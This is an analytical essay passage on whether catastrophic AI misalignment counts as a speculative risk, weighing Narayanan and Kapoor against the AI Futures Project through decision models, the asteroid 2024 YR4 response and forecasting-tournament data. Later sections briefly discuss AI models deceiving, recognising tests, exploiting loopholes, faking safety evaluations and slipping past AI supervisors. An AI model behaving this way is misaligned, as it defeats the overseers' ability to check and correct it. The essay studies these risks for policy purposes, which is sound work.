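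If a catastrophe depends on decisions nobody has made yet, part of the uncertainty is of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor associate with war, and research on AI systems cannot remove it. This is a more serious problem for the definition than the all-knowing god. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these decisions matter only if a dangerous system is technically possible, and that research can investigate whether it is.

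### Whether a mechanism exists and how often it works

That reply points to a better way of drawing the line. Asking whether there is any mechanism that could cause a disaster is different from asking how often a known mechanism will cause one. The probability of a catastrophe then has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(a mechanism exists) × P(catastrophe, if it exists)

The probability that nuclear war is possible is 1, because the missiles exist and nobody doubts that they work. The corresponding probability for an AI catastrophe may be lower. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a very capable AI could come to hide its aims and seize power, and a 25% chance that this would lead to a catastrophe if it were possible. The overall probability is then 5%. Research that settled whether such an AI was possible would change that figure to either 0% or 25%. No comparable discovery could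 change a 5% estimate for nuclear war in this way.

The example of the all-knowing god doesn't refute this version, because knowing that something will not happen doesn't settle whether it could have. Suppose the god foresees neither a nuclear war nor an AI catastrophe this century, and so gives each a probability of 0%. The missiles would still have destroyed cities if someone had launched them, whereas AI systems might have been unable to take over no matter what anyone did.

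The distinction is therefore coherent, but it does not separate the two dangers as neatly as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A nuclear weapon can certainly destroy a city, but nobody knows whether governments could stop a nuclear war after the first few explosions. Scoblic and Rosenberg call this one of the most persistent and contested questions in nuclear strategy, and it is the source of the gap between 18% and 65% in the table. If the catastrophe is the destruction of many cities, part of its mechanism is uncertain too.

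With AI, part of the mechanism is already visible, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that existing models show some deception. People disagree about whether this deception would persist and become dangerous in more capable systems. Research could show that catastrophic misalignment is a real risk, but it might never show that the risk is zero. Astronomers could rule out an impact by YR4 because they were measuring a single object, whereas a study showing that this year's models could not seize power would not cover next year's models or models built differently.

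### Social harms that also lack a model

The AI Futures Project also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of applying their standards inconsistently. Their essay lists social harms they take seriously, such as job losses, mass surveillance and the erosion of social trust. Nobody is sure whether AI will make people trust each other less or more, so the risk of lost trust may be zero, and nobody has a precise model of how AI would cause it. The AI Futures Project still thinks this harm is extremely plausible, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about it without a precise model while faulting estimates of AI catastrophe for lacking one.

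Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because these harms have precedents. The Industrial Revolution brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation, and they expect people and organisations to use AI for their own ends in a similar way. Social harms therefore differ from catastrophic misalignment if the distinction is about mechanisms. But past disruption doesn't show that AI will cause any particular harm, or even whether its effect on trust will be good or bad.

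Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing makes the charge harder to answer. In September 2025 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that technical progress is more predictable than the social effects of AI. Their example was Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*, which was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects. They added that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised, while the harm done by AI companions had surprised most observers. If social effects are this hard to foresee, many of the harms that worry Narayanan and Kapoor most are speculative in the ordinary sense.

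Consistency alone doesn't require a government to take catastrophic misalignment more seriously, since the government could instead take the social harms less seriously. What it plans to do about a harm also matters. The AI Futures Project asks whether efforts to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test for restrictions on freedom. This is a fair challenge to rules for developers, because a reasonable developer might doubt that AI entrenches discrimination. It is a weaker challenge to measures such as support for a free press, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. They would not demand proof before funding defences against dangerous AI either.

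### Acting as though uncertainty meant safety

The AI Futures Project's second objection is about how a government uses the class, and it applies even if the class is coherent. The group accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that when people are uncertain enough about a danger, they should "act as if" they are "certain that it's safe". It compares this to the commentators who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The objection is right as a point about reasoning. If the probability of a disaster could be anything from 0% to 10%, a government that treats it as zero is still relying on an estimate, the lowest in that range.

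It is less clear that Narayanan and Kapoor make this mistake. In the passages that the AI Futures Project quotes against them, they reject putting subjective probabilities into a cost-benefit analysis, which does not amount to telling governments to ignore the danger. Elsewhere, though, their essay comes closer to such advice than the AI Futures Project noticed. They write that if AI is normal technology, social harms become "far more important than the catastrophic ones", and they call this a "shift in focus that we recommend". It is therefore fair to say that they want catastrophic misalignment to have a lower priority, at least if they are right about AI, but not that they want governments to act as if they were certain of safety. A government that was certain would have no reason to fund early-warning systems or research on the danger. The objection applies more directly to Bareis and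 colleagues, who explicitly advocate shifting attention from the worst possible outcomes.

Giving speculative risks a lower priority also means ranking other work above them. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more research on questions that matter if AI is normal technology. The AI Futures Project replies that such research already dominates, since at major AI conferences, papers on problems like bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one.

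The objection is strongest against Narayanan and Kapoor's cautious support for openly released models. Their own test is that a policy should do no harm if they are wrong about superintelligence, and this support fails it because it depends on the danger being remote. They would answer that restricting open models also depends on an assumption, since it would do harm if AI turned out to be normal technology.

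Narayanan's forecasts suggest that he relies more on confidence than on uncertainty. In a debate on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2027. Both took AGI to mean AI that can do any economically valuable task. Narayanan put the chance by 2029 or 2030 at no more than 1%, and found one in a million more believable, because he thought many things would have to happen first, each of them unlikely. He thinks he has evidence that the danger is far off, so he is not inferring safety from ignorance. The dispute is then about how good that evidence is, and calling the risk speculative doesn't help to settle it.

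Part of that evidence has since weakened. In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies would not invest enough in controlling their systems. Narayanan replied that this mattered little, because the hospitals, law firms and other organisations that use AI would have to control it themselves or face lawsuits. He mentioned Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information. He also accepted that if capabilities accelerated massively and research on control did not, "then we're in a bad place". Fifteen months later, he and Kapoor admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

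The AI Futures Project also cites Nassim Taleb, who argues that policymakers underestimate "black swans", events that their models leave out. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of asking governments to ignore such events "even harder". But Taleb's warning supports Narayanan and Kapoor at least as well. They argue for resilience because a government needs to be able to withstand shocks it cannot foresee.

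### What both sides want governments to do

The AI Futures Project described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents" and said that many of their recommendations matched its own, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting duties and international cooperation. Narayanan had guessed in the Undark debate that the two sides would agree more easily on policy than on when AGI would arrive or how it would behave. Kokotajlo called this a bold claim, given how differently they saw the magnitude of the technology. He tested it by proposing laws that would make companies keep the public and the government informed about their progress, so that people would realise what was happening before it was too late. Narayanan strongly supported the idea and thought transparency would also help with the dangers that concerned him.

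In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two sides propose requiring developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would test models during training and at the end of it, and outside researchers would have legal protection. Both sides oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, though they disagree about how likely it is. They therefore want the public to learn quickly of safety incidents and new capabilities. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

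The AI Futures Project has since extended the idea of transparency to relations between countries. In a later scenario, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China are extremely open with each other about AI research in order to avoid a race.

None of these measures requires a government to decide whether catastrophic misalignment is speculative. The classification matters more for restrictions on who may build or own powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject and the AI Futures Project is willing to consider. Even here they disagree less than the essay implies, because the AI Futures Project says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It expects the companies' own systems to become dangerous long before open ones do, and would rather regulate companies and negotiate treaties between countries.

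## Whether to act now or wait for evidence

Two dangers can be equally probable and still call for different policies, because research could show that one of them does not exist. The probability of a catastrophe is q × r, where q is the chance that the danger is real and r is the chance that it strikes if it is real. One government faces a known danger, which is certain to be real (q = 100%) but has only a 5% chance of striking (r = 5%). Another faces a doubtful danger, which has only a 5% chance of being real (q = 5%) but is certain to strike if it is (r = 100%). Nuclear war is roughly a known danger, and the asteroid YR4 was a doubtful one. If either disaster would cost 1,000 (in billions of dollars, say), both governments have an expected loss of 50.

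### What an answer is worth

Suppose each government can buy full protection for 20. This is worth buying against either danger, because the expected loss is 50. The government facing the known danger has no reason to delay, since it would pay the same 20 later and run the risk in the meantime. The government facing the doubtful danger might save money by waiting. If research always shows in time whether the danger is real, that government pays nothing in 95% of cases and 20 in the other 5%, which is 1 on average. An immediate answer would be worth up to 19 to that government. Economists call this the value of information, meaning how much a decision improves on average if somebody answers a question first.

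The answer may come too late, however. Let w be the chance that, if the danger is real, the government finds out only when it can no longer protect itself. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.05 × [(1 − w) × 20 + w × 1,000] = 1 + 49w.

If w is 10%, waiting costs 5.9 on average, much less than the 20 it costs to buy protection now. If w is 50%, waiting costs 25.5 on average, so the government should act now. The two policies cost the same when 1 + 49w = 20, so waiting is cheaper only if w is below about 39%. For a disaster ten times as costly, waiting is cheaper only if w is below about 4%.

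For many real-world dangers, it is uncertain both whether the danger exists and whether it would strike if it did. Someone who puts q at 20% and r at 25% gets the same overall probability of 5%, but research is worth less to them because they are more likely to learn that they need the protection after all. Waiting then costs 4 + 46w, so it is the better choice only if w is below about 35%.

A government can also pay to get evidence sooner. Suppose w is 50% and spending 2 on monitoring and advance planning would reduce it to 10%. The expected cost would fall to 7.9, far lower than for protecting now or simply waiting. Several measures that both sides support, such as incident reporting duties and independent tests during training, could work this way.

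Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about w, though neither gives a number for it. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, and warns against waiting for "some level of certainty that might come too late". Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that if the world they describe comes about, people will be better able to prepare for whatever follows. Two people could therefore agree that catastrophic misalignment has a 5% chance of being real and still disagree about whether to act now, because they expect different amounts of warning.

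The example also assumes that protection works. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that what they call nonproliferation, limiting who can obtain powerful AI, would work. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that costs keep falling, and that malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. If protection worked only half the time, buying it now would cost 20 plus half the expected loss, or 45. Waiting would cost 26 + 24w, which is less than 45 as long as w is below about 79%. A government that doubts protection will work therefore has more reason to wait, even if it takes the danger just as seriously.

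### Choices that nobody can undo

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why it can be worth giving up an immediate benefit to keep a choice open. They considered land that could be either developed or left wild. Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. The valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages will build the dam. But if the planner will know the valley's value next year, waiting is better. If the valley turns out to be worth 0, the planner can build the dam and get 10, and if it turns out to be worth 18, the planner can keep it, for an average of 14. Waiting is worth more because the planner can still build the dam later but can't restore a flooded valley.

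Applied to AI, this argument seems to favour early restrictions, since nobody can undo human extinction. It also applies to the choice of whether to promote openly released models. A government that followed Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to promote them, and later changed course, could stop future releases but couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation may lock in business models and product categories too early, and that if powerful AI were limited to a few companies, only their researchers would have the access needed for safety research. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but companies that would have competed without it may never have formed.

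Both sides mention nuclear power, which shows how long such effects can last. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety concerns led to a backlash that many people think severely limited the technology's potential. The AI Futures Project regrets that countries did not build more nuclear power decades ago to limit climate change, and says a full return to it could take decades. The project offers this as an example of failing to prepare for a distant danger, but it is equally an example of a precaution against one danger that made another harder to deal with and that people could not quickly reverse.

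*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a technology that makes businesses in many sectors more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if no disaster has happened. When the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated businesses adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage.

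This is a case for gradual adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to happen anyway in work where mistakes are costly. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks would do little about the AI Futures Project's main worry, which is AI companies using their own systems to build better ones. The model's conclusion also depends on how people learn about a technology's faults. Caution does fairly little harm if evidence comes with time alone, but if people discover the faults mainly by using the technology, as developers of self-driving cars did, slow adoption also delays the discovery.

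### What the agencies did about YR4

Space agencies had to decide how long to wait for evidence about the asteroid YR4, which Narayanan and Kapoor chose as their example of a speculative risk. The agencies had agreed on rules in 2017, well before anyone had seen the asteroid. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of space agencies, set out the rules in *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*.

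| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Plan preparations on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Plan possible space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG described the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning people too late. Ground preparations have a higher threshold because planners first need to know roughly where the asteroid would land.

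*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, traces how the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth rose and then fell. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed closest to the Earth. They soon put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%. NASA's estimate reached 0.55% on 21 January 2025, passed 1% on 27 January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Two days later it was below 1%, and on 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network put the chance at 0.004% in its *Final Notification* (2025).

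The estimated chance of an impact often rises before it falls. Each new measurement narrows the band of paths that the asteroid might be on. While the Earth is still inside the band, it takes up a growing share of the narrowing band, so the probability rises. Once the band no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops almost to zero. The rising figures in January were not mistakes, even though the asteroid was never going to hit.

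The warning network notified the United Nations on 29 January, when the chance of impact was 1.3%. This was its first such notice outside exercises. On 4 February, the network decided to send another if the chance rose above 10% or fell below 1% (IAWN, 2025). The chance had also reached the level at which the space agencies were supposed to start planning missions, and the asteroid, at an estimated 40 to 90 metres, was probably large enough. But the agencies' advisory group said on its web page, *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, that it was too early for immediate action (31 January) and premature to recommend specific missions (5 February). It planned to reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view, or earlier if the threat grew.

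This decision to wait was sensible because w was low. The impact would have been almost eight years away, and NASA reasoned that the agencies would lose little time by delaying their plans for three months. The agencies also worked hard to get the answer sooner. According to Borzych, at least 63 telescopes and other facilities contributed more than 500 published observations, and several specialists began studying possible missions on their own initiative.

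The agencies therefore postponed the expensive response without setting the risk aside, and gave the cheap response, observation, a very high priority. NASA declined to assess the danger to particular places because it thought this would be irresponsible when the chance of an impact was around 1%. But the possibility that the true risk was zero was a reason to investigate it urgently. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal, but not the view that a danger can be ignored because it is "speculative".

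A government that plans to wait for evidence needs to have the means of collecting it before the danger appears. Radar can measure an asteroid's path very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The one suitable radar still operating could have observed YR4 only until about 29 December, and astronomers did not recognise that YR4 deserved special attention until after that. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, told Borzych that the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico would probably have ruled out the danger early on, but it collapsed in 2020. If the remaining telescopes had not settled the question by May 2025, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028.

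As the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth fell, the chance of its hitting the Moon rose, reaching about 4% by May 2025. An impact there could have thrown up enough debris to threaten astronauts and satellites orbiting the Earth. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) found that the best missions to inspect the asteroid would have had to launch in late 2028, which left about three years to develop a spacecraft. They thought that pushing the asteroid off course was impractical, but that a spacecraft or a nuclear explosion could break it up. Those missions could have launched at various times between late 2029 and April 2032. An agency that waited for the asteroid's return in 2028 would therefore have had little chance of building an inspection mission in time, but it could still have tried to break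 up the asteroid. The value of w depends on the response as well as the danger.

The answer again came early, because a team found two brief opportunities for the James Webb Space Telescope to see the asteroid in February 2026, when most people had assumed that nobody would see it before 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Julien de Wit and colleagues used the new images to calculate that the asteroid would miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres, plus or minus 800 kilometres. They also ruled out a collision with the Earth for the next hundred years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

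Governments can learn from this how to wait, but they know less about the risk from AI than the agencies knew about the asteroid. The agencies knew the date of the possible impact, understood the physics, and could say in advance when each telescope would lose sight of the asteroid. Nobody knows when an AI system might become capable of causing a catastrophe, and companies' own decisions can bring that date forward. It is much harder to know whether w is nearer to 5% or 50%.

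### What research has settled about misalignment

If catastrophic misalignment is a doubtful danger, research should gradually move q towards 0% or 100%. Recent experiments have mostly provided evidence about the early steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether AI systems will break rules to reach a goal. They have provided less evidence about whether such a system would seek power and whether people could stop it.

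Whether people could stop a dangerous AI system depends partly on how well several layers of defence work together. The layers that Narayanan and Kapoor propose include AI systems that judge or supervise other AI systems. If three supervisors each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If they make the same mistakes, as many as one in ten could get past. Researchers can test how often such supervisors fail together, so evidence could help to settle this part of the dispute.

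A finding should raise q only if it is more likely in a world where the danger is real than in one where it isn't. Both sides already expect AI systems to remain misaligned in small ways, so another example of a model cheating at a task should change q very little. If a finding were twice as likely in the dangerous world, someone with a q of 5% should raise it to about 9.5%. In the earlier example, this would reduce the highest acceptable w from 39% to 19%, so even a modest change in q can affect the decision.

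Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy. The prediction supports their broader claim that AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI, which would make AI easier to control. The AI Futures Project agreed that some error is unavoidable, but saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It pointed out that superforecasters had outperformed earlier experts, and that better methods of combining forecasts had then done better than individual forecasters.

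Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Forecasting contests can test this, but a tie would not settle it, since AI might have reached the same limit as people or be about to overtake them. If AI pulls well ahead over the next few years, Narayanan and Kapoor will have lost one reason for thinking people can keep control. Even then, a system that forecasts elections well may not have dangerous aims or the power to act on them. And if AI does no better than people at forecasting, it might still outperform them at other tasks, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems.

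The International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addressed the danger more directly in its second edition, published in February 2026. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The conclusion that systems lacked these capabilities is ten months old and applies only to the systems that existed then, so it provides little evidence about the value of q for later ones.

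The same report found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes waiting riskier, because a dangerous model could look safe until people were relying on it. Observing YR4 could not affect its path, but testing an AI model may affect its behaviour, so the value of a reassuring result depends on how well a dangerous model could fake it. Suppose q is 5% for a model, and a safe model would always pass a certain test. A pass lowers q to about 0.5% if a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, but only to about 4% if it would pass 80% of the time.

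## Whether catastrophe probabilities can be trusted

A government's decision to act or wait may depend entirely on its estimate of the chance of disaster. In the earlier example, paying 20 to prevent a loss of 1,000 is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is 5% but not if it is 0.05%. Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ by more than this factor of 100. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not rely on any of these estimates.

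A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases (an inductive estimate), a model (deductive) or personal judgement (subjective). One argument against trusting estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI is that none of these methods can convince a sceptic.

### Past cases, models and judgement

An inductive estimate is only as good as the match between the past cases and the new one. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future tosses. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers are used for comparison, which is good enough for the insurer. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent in 2015. It could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal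 from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that predicting political events differs only in degree, since choosing a reference class always takes intuition.

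A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of attempts to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need, assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the assumption has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

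That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster's judgement still needs to be based on past cases or a model, and that relying on judgement only lets the forecaster avoid explaining that basis. Superforecasters train themselves to combine many kinds of information and resist common biases. This has worked well in geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it can help much where there is little evidence to combine.

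### Informed people who disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most thorough attempt to collect considered estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers from June to October 2022, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, offered bonuses for persuasive arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, it also rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

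The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. People within each group disagreed even more. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, while the bottom quarter gave figures too close to zero to read on the published graph. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, and 200 times for extinction by 2030.

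Narayanan and Kapoor found the participants' written reasons more informative than the numbers. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades people to give it control of critical systems, or one that cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. Others thought an AI would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they do not think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

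Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong.

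The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The other half were experts worried about AI, whom the institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and through effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The institute reported that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

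Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about timing. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both put the chance that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

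The organisers also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. A few years of research therefore seems unlikely to produce agreement, although a government can act before everyone agrees. One sceptic thought the gap made no practical difference, because governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die as to a 25% chance.

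### Whether a track record can show who is right

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but people can check how well the forecaster has predicted other things. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Forecasting contests also use scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between her forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

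Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score can show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability, and so does G, except that G never gives a figure below 1%.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.5%, so F gives 0.5% and G gives 1%. Usually the event doesn't happen, and F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.005. One time in 200 it does happen, and G's score is better by about 0.69. On average, F leads by only about 0.0015 in this example, and F and G differ on only one question in a hundred. Over all questions, F's average lead is about 0.000025 per question, while luck can easily move the score on a single question by several tenths.

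Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of being ahead. Under the Brier score, which treats 0.5% and 1% almost the same, they would need to answer about a trillion. If G's lowest probability is ε, the number of questions is proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get a luckier set. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. Under the same assumptions, either score would then require roughly 100,000 questions, and F and G would disagree on only about 1,000 of those. The numbers are also large because G exaggerates very little: when G says 1%, the true probability is 0.5% on average. Narayanan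 and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and an error that large is much easier to catch.

The simplest way to check whether a forecaster's small probabilities are too high is to look only at the questions on which she said 1%. If her forecasts are right and the questions are independent, the chance that none of 299 such events happens is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. About 300 questions without an event would therefore count against her forecasts at the 95% level that scientists often use. Lower forecasts take far more questions to test.

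| Forecast | Independent questions, with no event, that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

A forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks can therefore be detected for forecasts of around 1%, if the exaggeration is large, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it "simply empirically undetectable". But 300 questions would be too few to tell whether the right figure was one in ten thousand or one in a million. The questions would also have to concern unrelated events, because 300 questions about the same war would provide little more evidence than one.

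Even a forecaster who passed this test would have shown skill only at predicting ordinary rare events, such as coups or bank failures, for which she can look up past frequencies and adjust for what is unusual about the present case. To estimate the chance of extinction from AI, she has to judge whether a mechanism that nobody has seen would work, and a record of using statistics well does not show that she can do that. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to take the announcement more seriously.

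Forecasting researchers accept much of this. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to criticism from Nassim Taleb, say that the superforecasting programme never aimed to estimate extreme risks. It was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it needed questions that would be settled quickly. *Long range subjective probability* covers a longer period, using forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, but these are about national borders and nuclear-weapon status, which change slowly and for familiar reasons. *Improving judgments of existential risk* adds that short-range forecasts help with existential risk only if they concern events that really would come before a catastrophe. Statisticians are developing better tools, such as the method in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), which can show whether forecasters give extreme outcomes too much or too little probability.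 But this method still needs outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor do think it can be useful to forecast AI milestones, because milestones occur often enough for forecasters to build a track record. But they warn that the milestones must be meaningful. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy.

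The tournament has since provided a small record of this kind, as 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

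| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These should count as fewer than four separate mistakes, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to make all of them. On the full set of questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if policymakers trusted any of the tournament's estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that subject experts were worse at forecasting.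 The new results don't support that preference, and on AI the experts did better.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100, for AI or for any other danger. So far, then, their track records do not show whether the higher or the lower estimates are more reliable.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that has reason to fear the change will be bad. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a high estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment, and that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would reveal whether election forecasters consistently favoured incumbents, but nothing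 similar can correct forecasts of extinction.

The mix of participants in the tournament supports part of this. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophe. People who have made existential risk their career give even higher estimates. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 summit for leaders in the field shared their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100, and the median was 25%.

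But people may also join a field because they have studied the evidence and found it alarming. Most seismologists probably think earthquakes are important, and that doesn't make their estimates too high. Because of selection, the views of people who work on AI safety are a poor guide to what experts in general think, but we can't tell from this which group is right.

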